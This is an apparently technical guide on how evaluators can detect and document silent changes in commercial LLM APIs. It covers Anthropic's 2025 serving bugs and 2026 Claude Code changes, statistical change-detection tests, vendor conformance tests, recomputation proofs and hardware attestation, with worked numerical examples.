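The routing fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Once a message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used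 Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon Bedrock, the share never rose above 0.18%, so an evaluator's risk depended heavily on which company's API they used.

On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. As a result, some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

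The compiler fault appeared after Anthropic fixed a rounding problem. Claude calculated token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU compiler carried out some of the steps in FP32. Parts of the program could therefore pick different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out of the candidates. Anthropic added a workaround for temperature 0 in December 2024. In late August 2025 it fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault for Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

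Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the postmortem, as quoted by Willison (2025). The public incident report, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), begins on 9 September, five weeks after the first fault appeared. It dates one fault, apparently the compiler fault on Haiku 3.5, from 26 August to 5 September, while the postmortem dates the compiler fault from 25 August to 4 September. Anyone checking an old score against such dates should allow a day or two on either side.

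### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse, but this time the API was working normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to changes in products built on the API, including Claude Code and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because high effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. It announced the change within the product and reversed it on 7 April. On 26 March, it released an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code clear the reasoning on every later turn of that session as well, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

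On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages. The line limited Claude's text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the line on 20 April.

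The table lists what an evaluator could have found in their own log for each of the six cases.

| Fault or change | Dates | What the log would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From 5 August 2025, fixed between 4 and 18 September | No field identified the server. The time and the platform would later show whether a run was at risk |
| TPU configuration | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Stray characters in the saved answers |
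| Compiler fault | From 25 August 2025, reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | No field. The time and the model name would later show whether a run was at risk |
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | The effort value in each outgoing request |
| Cleared reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | The clearing option in the outgoing requests, and fewer input tokens read from the cache |
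| New line in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | A different hash for the system prompt |

Claude Code assembles the requests it sends to the API, so a log of those requests would have shown all three 2026 changes. The 2025 faults happened on Anthropic's side, and only the stray characters would have been visible in the responses at the time.

Providers also rewrite API software that already works. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026), Anthropic moved its main API from Python to Rust and cut processor use by 70%. Claude wrote the code in a week, but checking it took months. A rewrite like this should not change the model's answers, but outsiders can only check this by testing.

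### Why the score is a poor alarm

The postmortem does not report how much accuracy fell on misrouted requests, so suppose it fell by 20 points. If 16% of an evaluation's requests went to the wrong servers, the score would fall by 0.16 × 20, or 3.2 points.

That is about six of the 198 questions. For the model in the earlier example, which averages 75%, chance alone gives the score of a single run a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the difference between two runs a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so a drop of 3.2 points would not stand out. Averaging ten runs before the fault and ten during it would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 1.1 points, which is enough to notice the drop, but few evaluators could finish ten runs within the worst hour. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the loss would have been 0.16 points, and the evaluator would have needed nearly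 2,000 runs before the fault and as many during it.

The average loss also doesn't show that such a fault can affect some runs much more than others. An agent's task is one long conversation, and follow-up messages tended to stay on the same server, so one agent could spend most of a task on the wrong server while another agent working on the same task never reached it.

A score records only whether each answer is right, which discards most of the information in the output. Researchers have developed more sensitive tests that look for any systematic difference in the output, whether or not the answers are right.

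### Comparing two collections of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The evaluator collects several answers to each of a set of prompts from a reference and from the API, using the same settings. For an open-weight model, the reference can be the published weights running on the evaluator's own machine. For a closed model, it has to be the same API at an earlier date.

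In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt at temperature 1 and stopped each answer at 50 tokens. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same token. Apart from a scaling factor, the test then calculates

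D = A + B − 2C

where A is the average similarity between two reference answers to the same prompt, B is the average between two API answers, and C is the average between one answer of each kind. If both sides run the same model in the same way, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. Suppose that two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, two API answers at 24, and a mixed pair at only 18. Then D is 20 + 24 − 36, or 8.

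To check whether a D of 8 could be due to chance, the evaluator can use a permutation test. For each prompt, they pool all the answers and split them at random into two new groups. They then recalculate D and repeat the whole process a thousand times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles with a D of 8 or more. If only ten shuffles reach 8, the p-value is 0.01 and the two sides probably differ.

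The test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false alarm rate, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes were compressing the weights into fewer bits and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as coming from a particular service. The test was much worse at telling a model running in FP16 from the same model in FP32. This is often an advantage, because few evaluators would consider those two different models.

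In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the FP16 and FP32 versions of the model, and 11 did. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while Azure's, Deepinfra's and Together's passed them all. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which did not see the results before publication.) Each audit cost less than a dollar.

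Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the official weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a programming test. Two versions of a model can fail the same problems while writing very different wrong answers.

A failed test is stronger evidence that the model has changed than a passed test is that it hasn't. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the answers of both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on a mathematics benchmark and a science benchmark. According to the paper, passing does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

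### Tracking the first token's logprobs

If an API returns logprobs, the evaluator needs far less output to detect a change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and request one token, along with the logprobs of the most probable candidates. Each request returns 5 to 20 logprobs, depending on the provider. Most changes to a model alter all its weights, so they usually shift these logprobs even though the prompt is unrelated to the change.

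The logprobs also vary from one request to the next for the reasons covered earlier, such as a different batch size, so a single mismatch proves nothing. Logprob tracking therefore compares averages. The evaluator sends the request several times in each of two periods and averages each token's logprob within each period. If a token is missing from one response's list, the lowest logprob in that response takes its place. The test statistic is

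S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

where aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average logprobs in the two periods and n is the number of tokens.

Suppose there are only two tokens. The first token's average log probability goes from −0.30 in November to −0.38 in January, and the second's goes from −1.50 to −1.30. The absolute differences are 0.08 and 0.20, so S, their mean, is 0.14. This means the first token's probability has fallen from about 74% to 68%, and the second's has risen from about 22% to 27%. A tester who saw only the chosen tokens would need nearly 500 answers from each period to have a 50% chance of detecting this shift at the 5% significance level.

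An S of 0.14 could come from normal variation in the logprobs, so the evaluator again runs a permutation test. They mix the responses from both periods, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate S. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles give a value of at least 0.14, the p-value is 0.004. If 300 do, the p-value is 0.3 and the shift could easily be noise.

The shuffling assumes that responses from the two periods are interchangeable if the model has not changed. That assumption can fail when the evaluator collects one group at noon and the other at midnight, because heavier traffic may mean larger batches and slightly different logprobs. Spreading both samples over a full day makes this kind of false alarm less likely.

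### Watching inputs where two tokens tie

Many APIs return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for these APIs called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token.

The reason for using ties follows from the formula for token probabilities. If only two tokens are in play and the first one's logit is higher by d, its probability at temperature T is

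p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

With an exact tie, d is 0 and each token has a 50% chance. If a small change to the model raises d to 0.01, p becomes 50.25% at temperature 1, which is hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, p becomes 99.995%, so a prompt that used to produce two different tokens now almost always produces the same one. If d goes from 2 to 2.01, as it might with an ordinary prompt, the output at a very low temperature is the same token every time, both before and after the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become almost undetectable with ordinary prompts and very easy to detect with border inputs.

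Exact ties are common in practice because of limited arithmetic precision and variation between requests, though in theory they should almost never happen. To find them, B3IT sends short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that give more than one answer, which are called border inputs. For most of the services tested, finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests. B3IT then collects 50 reference answers for each chosen input and later checks whether the mixture of answers is still there.

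If an input is a true 50/50 tie, the chance of ten identical answers in a row is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002, so ten identical answers are good evidence that the tie has broken. Three are too few, because a true tie gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. The researchers' standard setting uses three answers to each of five inputs. The chance that five true ties would all give three identical answers is 0.25⁵, or about 0.001. With hourly checks, this would still happen by chance about nine times a year.

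For many inputs, the model's answers are not evenly split between tokens. If one token comes up 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten answers will all be identical. The evaluator needs the 50 reference answers to know what split to expect.

### Sensitivity and cost

To compare such tests fairly, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange as part of their work on logprobs. It produces 58 altered versions of a model. Some are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. Others have some of their weights removed or random noise added. The first study applied it to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 altered versions.

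The researchers measured each test's success by its AUC, the probability that the test gives a higher value to a randomly chosen comparison with an altered model than to a randomly chosen comparison between two samples from the same model. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. As a simple alternative, the researchers also tested whether accuracy had changed on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

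| Test | What the API must offer | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| B3IT | Text at temperature 0 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The B3IT result comes from the later study, which used nine models and a wider range of changes, so small differences between its AUC and the others mean little. The 95% intervals for logprob tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) also overlap, but the difference in cost is clear.

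The costs are based on the GPT-4.1 prices used in the studies, but they don't all cover the same number of requests. Judging by the token counts, the first three rows cover sending each prompt once an hour. At that rate, collecting ten responses for one side of a comparison would take ten hours. Sending ten logprob requests every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, much closer to the B3IT figure, which covers 15 requests an hour.

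Logprob tracking could reliably detect a change when about one weight in 1,000 was removed. The algebra questions required the removal of one in 16, and model equality testing required the removal of half. All the tests had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, because it changed the model far less per step than ordinary fine-tuning.

TinyChange covers only lasting changes to a model's weights, not intermittent faults like the misrouting, in which most requests still reach a healthy server. When 16% of requests are misrouted, there is a 17% chance that ten test requests all reach healthy servers. If one or two are misrouted, averaging them with the other responses hides much of the difference. Also plotting the individual logprobs can help detect this kind of fault, since a few responses may differ clearly from the rest.

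### What monitoring has found

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking on 189 endpoints from ten providers, sending a request every hour for more than four months in 2025. They flagged a suspected change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint, so the invented value of 0.14 would not have counted. They still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

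Not all the endpoints were monitored for the whole period. Their combined monitoring time was 42.8 years, which gives 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, the chance of one happening during a week-long evaluation is just under 2%. The chance of at least one change between two scores taken a year apart from the same endpoint is 58%.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. Most of the endpoints served such models, so the count alone doesn't show that these models change more often, but the rates by provider suggest that they do. OpenAI and xAI, which served their own closed models, had one suspected change in 9.7 years of combined monitoring, while the other eight providers had 36 in 33.1 years.

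Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real changes. The researchers wrote to xAI, Fireworks, Lambda and Nebius about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. In one case, the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because the tokenizer had changed superficially.

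For B3IT, the researchers first looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 78% of the endpoints, though some of these endpoints charged for reasoning tokens on every request. The method could not work on two Amazon endpoints because the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

The actual monitoring was smaller, covering 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days. A shift counted as a change if it lasted at least four days. Eight did, and public evidence confirms one of them. Together's changelog says that on 29 January 2026 it redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. An evaluator who kept using the old name would have been testing the new model.

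### What an alarm leaves open

These tests can't identify the cause of a change, because new GPUs, a compressed copy of the weights and an edited system prompt can all change the first token's logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which X users got a version of xAI's model Grok with an altered system prompt. People at xAI blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the other.

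An alarm can occur even when the score hasn't changed. Logprob tracking can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which may have no visible effect on a model's science answers. An evaluator should treat an alarm as a reason to rerun some questions, and should not correct or discard a score because of it alone.

A test that finds no change doesn't prove that nothing changed. A test that reads one token after the letter "x" can't detect a lower limit on answer length, a broken tool-call parser or a change that only affects long prompts. Some of Artificial Analysis' endpoints lost the most points to faults of these kinds. A B3IT test at temperature 0 may also miss a fault that affects an evaluation at temperature 1, because many services behaved differently at exactly 0 than at temperatures just above it. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that these services have special code for that value,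 like Anthropic's workaround of December 2024.

A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test prompts and keep answering them as it did before the change. Doing this would risk its reputation, and evaluators can make it harder by varying the prompts.

The most practical obstacle is limited API access. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, and only 164 (23%) returned logprobs. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes each test request about 12 times as expensive, although a year of hourly requests would still cost less than $2. GPT-6 Astra offers neither logprobs nor a temperature setting, so neither of the cheap tests works on it as designed, and evaluators have to compare collections of its answers.

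### A routine for an evaluation

**Before the run,** the evaluator picks a test that the API allows and collects reference responses. For logprob tracking, 24 requests spread over a full day are a reasonable start. The evaluator can then check the test's threshold by comparing the odd-numbered responses with the even-numbered ones. Both groups come from the same day, so if the test shows a difference, the threshold is probably too low.

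Evaluators should also prepare about 20 control questions that resemble the real test and run them with the same settings and tools. At least one question should need a very long answer and at least one should need a tool call, to catch faults that a one-token test misses. Evaluators should save several answers to each question, along with the token counts and stop reasons.

During the run, the evaluator should send the test requests through the same address, account and provider as the evaluation, because a fault may affect only one route. Sending them at regular intervals among the real questions shows roughly when a change happened. The evaluator should also put the questions in random order. If all the chemistry questions came last, a change halfway through could look like a weakness in chemistry.

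A simple search of the answers for characters from unexpected scripts would have caught the TPU fault. If a fault visibly spoils 16% of answers at random, a sample of 20 has a 97% chance of including at least one bad answer. If it spoils 0.8%, a 95% chance requires about 370 answers. The search should therefore cover every answer in the evaluation, not just the controls.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. Over a two-day run, hourly tests at the 5% level would give two or three even if nothing changed. After a positive result, the evaluator can collect a fresh sample and test again before interrupting the run. Requiring both tests to be positive cuts the expected number of false alarms to about 0.1 if the two samples are independent.

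If the change is confirmed, the evaluator should report the results from before and after it separately, because a combined average describes neither version. Suppose that five complete runs of 198 questions came before the change and five came after. Using the earlier figure of 2.5 points per run, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1.6 points. A measured drop of one point would then have a 95% interval from a drop of about four points to a gain of about two. The evaluator could report that the service changed with no visible effect on the score, but could not rule out a loss of three points. More runs on the new version would narrow the interval somewhat, but the evaluator cannot run the old version again unless the provider brings it back.

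After the run, the evaluator repeats the reference requests and control questions and compares the results with the first set. This can catch a lasting change too small for the hourly tests to detect. It will miss a fault that began and ended between the two sets, but the provider may report one later, so the evaluator also checks its status page and changelog for the next couple of months. Anthropic published its postmortem on 17 September 2025, six weeks after the misrouting began. Someone who had tested Sonnet 4 in August could then have used the time of each request to find the answers that might have been affected and rerun those questions.

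The environment record should include the test, the threshold, the times and the result, even if the test detected no change. It should also include the raw responses, because a later evaluator can use them as the reference for a new comparison and has no other way to get them.

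## Getting proof from the provider of what it ran

Outside tests can show that a service has changed, but they can't identify the serving stack. The provider could supply that information in several ways, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| What the provider supplies | What an evaluator can learn | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| Changelog | Which changes the provider chose to announce | Common |
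| Fingerprint of the whole stack | Whether anything changed between two requests | OpenAI has deprecated its partial version |
| Access for a conformance test | Whether the service behaves like the developer's own | Kimi models |
| Answers that others can recompute | Whether the stated model and settings produced an answer | Spot checks of open-weight models |
| Signed hardware report | Which chip, firmware and software image a server runs | Confidential cloud servers; benchmarks run this way are still prototypes |

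A changelog costs almost nothing, but it can't include faults the provider hasn't noticed, such as those in Anthropic's servers in August 2025.

A provider could offer a better fingerprint than OpenAI's by hashing its environment record and publishing a list of the fields the hash covers. Separate hashes for the weights, engine, hardware and chat template would also show which of them had changed. The provider would need to add a secret random number to each part before hashing it, or a competitor could hash likely combinations of GPU and engine version until one matched. Evaluators would still have to trust the provider to hash the true record.

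### Conformance tests

A conformance test checks whether a service behaves as the model's developer intended. Moonshot AI, the company that develops the Kimi models, built one after users complained about unreliable tool calls. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API. It first measures whether the model calls a tool on the same requests:

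F1 = 2 × (requests on which both call a tool) / (provider's calls + Moonshot's calls)

It then measures what share of the provider's tool calls fit the required format. Even Moonshot's API does not match itself perfectly, because sampling is random. Its average F1 across repeated runs was 84% for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, so Moonshot accepts any F1 above 80%. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025.

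| Service | Tool calls | F1 | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | – | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | At least 80% | 100% |
| SGLang, the open-source engine | 1,269 | At least 80% | 73.1% |
| Together | 1,266 | At least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Nebius's version called tools about half as often as Moonshot's. Even if all 644 of its calls had been on the right requests, its F1 could not have exceeded 67%.

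The format errors probably have a different cause. Together and three other providers all scored between 72% and 73%, almost the same as SGLang, so they may have been running an engine that did not force tool calls into the right format. Moonshot recommends using one that does. It also tells providers to rename the IDs of earlier tool calls, which its own API does automatically before the model receives the request. Someone could therefore run the correct weights and still get worse results. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes using the test to debug vLLM, and recommends copies of Kimi K2 with chat templates newer than a particular commit.

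F1 can make a serious fault look minor. On Kimi K2 Thinking, the provider Chutes called a tool on 3,657 of 4,000 requests, compared with Moonshot's 1,958, and got an F1 of 68.1%, below Moonshot's threshold of 73% for this model. A service that called a tool on every request would have scored about 66%, so the number of calls is worth publishing alongside the F1.

Moonshot released a broader test with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark scores users reported to wrong sampling settings, so the new test first checks that the API enforces the correct ones. It then covers images, long answers, tool calls and coding. One part runs the 2025 AIME problems 32 times, because some faults show up in long answers but not in short ones. The whole test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

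Moonshot has published half of the tool-call requests, so anyone can repeat the check, but a provider could also recognise those requests and handle them differently. Moonshot also competes with the companies it grades, because it sells access to its models. A pass shows that the service behaved correctly on the day of the test, but not which GPU or engine it used.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

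If the weights are public, a verifier can check a provider's answers by running the model on each prompt and answer together. The model computes the logits at every position in one fast pass, as in LLM-42's replays.

With greedy decoding, the verifier checks whether each of the provider's tokens had the highest logit. With random sampling, both sides need the same seed and the same sampling method. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) add seeded noise to the logits, as SGLang's deterministic mode does, and pick the token with the highest total. The verifier recreates the noise, computes the totals, and subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total. The difference is zero if the provider's token is the one the verifier would have picked.

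Suppose the verifier's total is 21.40 for "know" and 21.37 for "have", and the provider picked "have". The gap is 0.03, which could easily come from rounding. A gap of 1.5 would be suspicious. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B correctly on different GPUs, only about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.15. When they compressed the weights to 4 bits, about one in 100 had a gap above 1.04.

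A single large gap proves little, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from correct runs on several kinds of hardware. This table shows how the AUC rises with the number of tokens for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. (As before, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

| Tokens checked | Weights in 4 bits | Stored intermediate results in 8 bits | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
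|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Checking 10,000 tokens should cost a few cents at typical prices. The small temperature change was hard to detect because the correct runs also differed from one another. A few thousand tokens were enough when the verifier used the same GPU type and engine as the provider.

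Mixed hardware and software are therefore a problem for this method. With the verifier on an H200, correct runs of the Qwen model on an A100 had an average gap of 0.02, the same as runs with intermediate results in 8 bits. Runs with the correct weights in Hugging Face's software had an average gap of 0.06, slightly more than the 4-bit version's 0.05. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main comparison, and say that users have to decide whether such differences are acceptable.

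They also audited five public services for Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using greedy decoding and about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the BF16 model. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, as advertised. Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. The audit needed no help from the providers, but a dishonest provider could evade it by running the proper model only for requests at temperature 0.

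**Saving proof from inside the model.** A cooperating provider can make recomputation more sensitive. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves the 128 largest numbers in the model's last hidden layer after every 32 tokens. Rounding affects large numbers least. The verifier recomputes the saved numbers and compares, among other things, their exponents, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size.

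In correct runs on different GPUs and attention kernels, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed, below the limit of 38. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt changed at least 67, and using a different model changed at least 125. The proof takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 14 MB for the 1.7 million output tokens in the earlier API run example.

TOPLOC doesn't reliably distinguish 8-bit from BF16 arithmetic, and it can't check how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could generate the answer with a small model and then run the large model over it to produce a valid proof. Karvonen and colleagues' shared-seed test would catch this. Their own version of the saved proof reached an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights with just two tokens, and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

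TOPLOC has been used outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with answers generated on computers the developers did not control. The developers used TOPLOC to check random batches, rewarding valid ones and penalising invalid ones. If a verifier checks 5% of batches, someone who cheats on 60 batches has about a 95% chance of being caught.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle verify the calculation without anyone repeating it, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would need about 23 days to produce a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

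An outsider can't use any of these recomputation methods to check a closed model, because they require the model's weights. The developer can still use these methods to check its own servers.

### How a signed hardware report works

Remote attestation lets someone verify a distant machine without having access to it. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates and encrypts so that even its operator shouldn't be able to read or alter what is inside. For a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, the main steps are:

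1. The evaluator sends a random number, called a nonce. The report must include it, so the provider can't reuse an old report.
2. The GPU measures its firmware, hardware configuration and start-up state, and signs the measurements and the nonce with its own key.
3. The evaluator's software checks that the key's certificate comes from NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked it.
4. The software compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for its drivers and firmware.
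5. The processor signs a separate report on the virtual machine, which contains the operating system and the inference engine. Intel and NVIDIA each provide a service for verifying their own part.

According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the signed result includes the GPU model, the driver and firmware versions, and whether debugging was on. These details would fill several fields otherwise marked unknown in a record for an API run. The GPU's report does not cover the weights, the engine or the number format.

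It doesn't fully cover the driver either. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user modified the driver's kernel module and the GPU still passed. A reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads, not the kernel driver. The processor's report on the virtual machine has to cover the kernel driver.

### Running a whole benchmark under attestation

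Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extend attestation to the score. The developer sends encrypted weights to the protected environment, and the evaluator sends encrypted questions and test code. Neither can read the other's files. The environment hashes all the files, runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes to the score. This statement goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model, another protected environment checks that the model's weights have the same hash.

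The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's processors, without a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. That makes it about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. (Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 times, which matches the cost of the ordinary processor.)

Newer GPUs can run in a confidential mode, which greatly reduces the overhead of attestation. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on one H100. In confidential mode, throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5%, and the wait for the first token rose by 22% and 28%. (They report the throughput losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower speed.) Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of only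 1–3% on well-configured B200s, but 30–40% with some standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, though they describe their configurations in detail.

Confidential mode may also change the model's answers. Asad and Grunseid explain that this mode blocks one fast way of combining results between GPUs and disables the timer that autotuning software uses to choose kernels. Different kernels can round differently, so a score from an attested server might not exactly match one from an ordinary server with the same GPU. Both studies measured speed but did not compare the answers.

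### What a valid signature leaves open

A signed hash of the software is of little use if nobody knows what the software does. An engine that secretly shortened every answer would also have a valid hash. Schnabl and colleagues therefore want the software image and its build instructions to be public, so that anyone can rebuild the image and compare hashes. If these aren't public, the evaluator learns only whether two runs used the same image, which a good fingerprint would also show. The software also has to log each request's settings and batch sizes, because a report on the machine doesn't include them.

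A large service may spread an evaluation over many servers with different chips, and a report from one server does not cover the rest. The provider would have to link every answer to the report from the server that produced it. False alarms are also possible. NVIDIA permanently switches off faulty memory channels on some of its GPUs, and older drivers did not recognise the repair, so healthy GPUs could fail attestation.

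Evaluators also have to trust the chip maker, because the process depends on its keys and reference values. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from different makers. That makes a false result less likely, but gives an attacker more places to steal the weights or questions from.

The provider's physical control of the machines is a more serious weakness. According to SecurityWeek, researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can extract the keys used for attestation, including keys that could undermine NVIDIA's GPU reports. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel (2025) both treat such attacks as outside what the companies' products protect against. A signed report is therefore good evidence that there were no mistakes or remote tampering, but weaker evidence that the provider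 did not deliberately cheat.

Attestation is already a commercial product. NVIDIA runs a public verification service, and Google Cloud has an interface that accepts NVIDIA's GPU reports. But customers mostly use attestation to protect their data, and proving a cloud server's identity still falls far short of attaching such proof to every answer from a commercial model API.

### Why providers keep details private

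One reason for a provider to withhold its exact software versions is that attackers could look up known flaws in them. Hashes avoid most of this risk, and the provider could publish the versions after upgrading.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Schnabl and colleagues' design keeps the weights private, but a company that has spent years on its inference engine may not want to publish that either. An independent auditor could inspect the code in private and confirm which hash belongs to it. Evaluators would then have to trust the auditor, but they wouldn't need to see the code.

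Providers also want to be free to optimise. Ong and colleagues list lower precision, compressed intermediate results, altered weights and changed system prompts among the ways providers might cut costs or pursue commercial goals. Recording such changes doesn't prevent them, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that providers could offer a standard sampling mode for verification alongside their own. A provider may still worry that customers will object to every change they can see, including harmless ones. That concern is fair for a new kernel, but not for a compressed model sold under the original's name, which is the kind of change customers have the most reason to want to know about.

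## Publishing the record and comparing scores with it

Other people can use an environment record only if the evaluator publishes it with the score, and few do. To measure how few, Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers accepted at five leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2023 and 2025. They then searched these for papers whose authors had run an open-weight language model on their own machines.

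### How little papers report

The researchers first used a keyword search to remove papers that were clearly irrelevant. A language model acting as a judge, a compressed version of Qwen3 235B, then picked out the 9,018 papers that described running a model locally and searched each one for the name of an inference engine and a link to the authors' code. A separate program checked the linked GitHub repositories for files that list the software the code needs. The researchers also checked a random sample by hand at each stage. They follow their own advice by stating that the judge ran in vLLM 0.13.0 with greedy decoding.

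They sorted the papers into four tiers according to what a reader gets.

| Tier | What the paper provides | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither an engine's name nor code | 1,437 | 16% |
| 1 | An engine's name, but no code | 820 | 9% |
| 2 | Code, but no list of the software it needs | 1,778 | 20% |
| 3 | Code and such a list | 3,860 | 43% |
| – | A link to an empty or deleted repository | 460 | 5% |
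| – | A link to another kind of page, which the program did not check | 663 | 7% |

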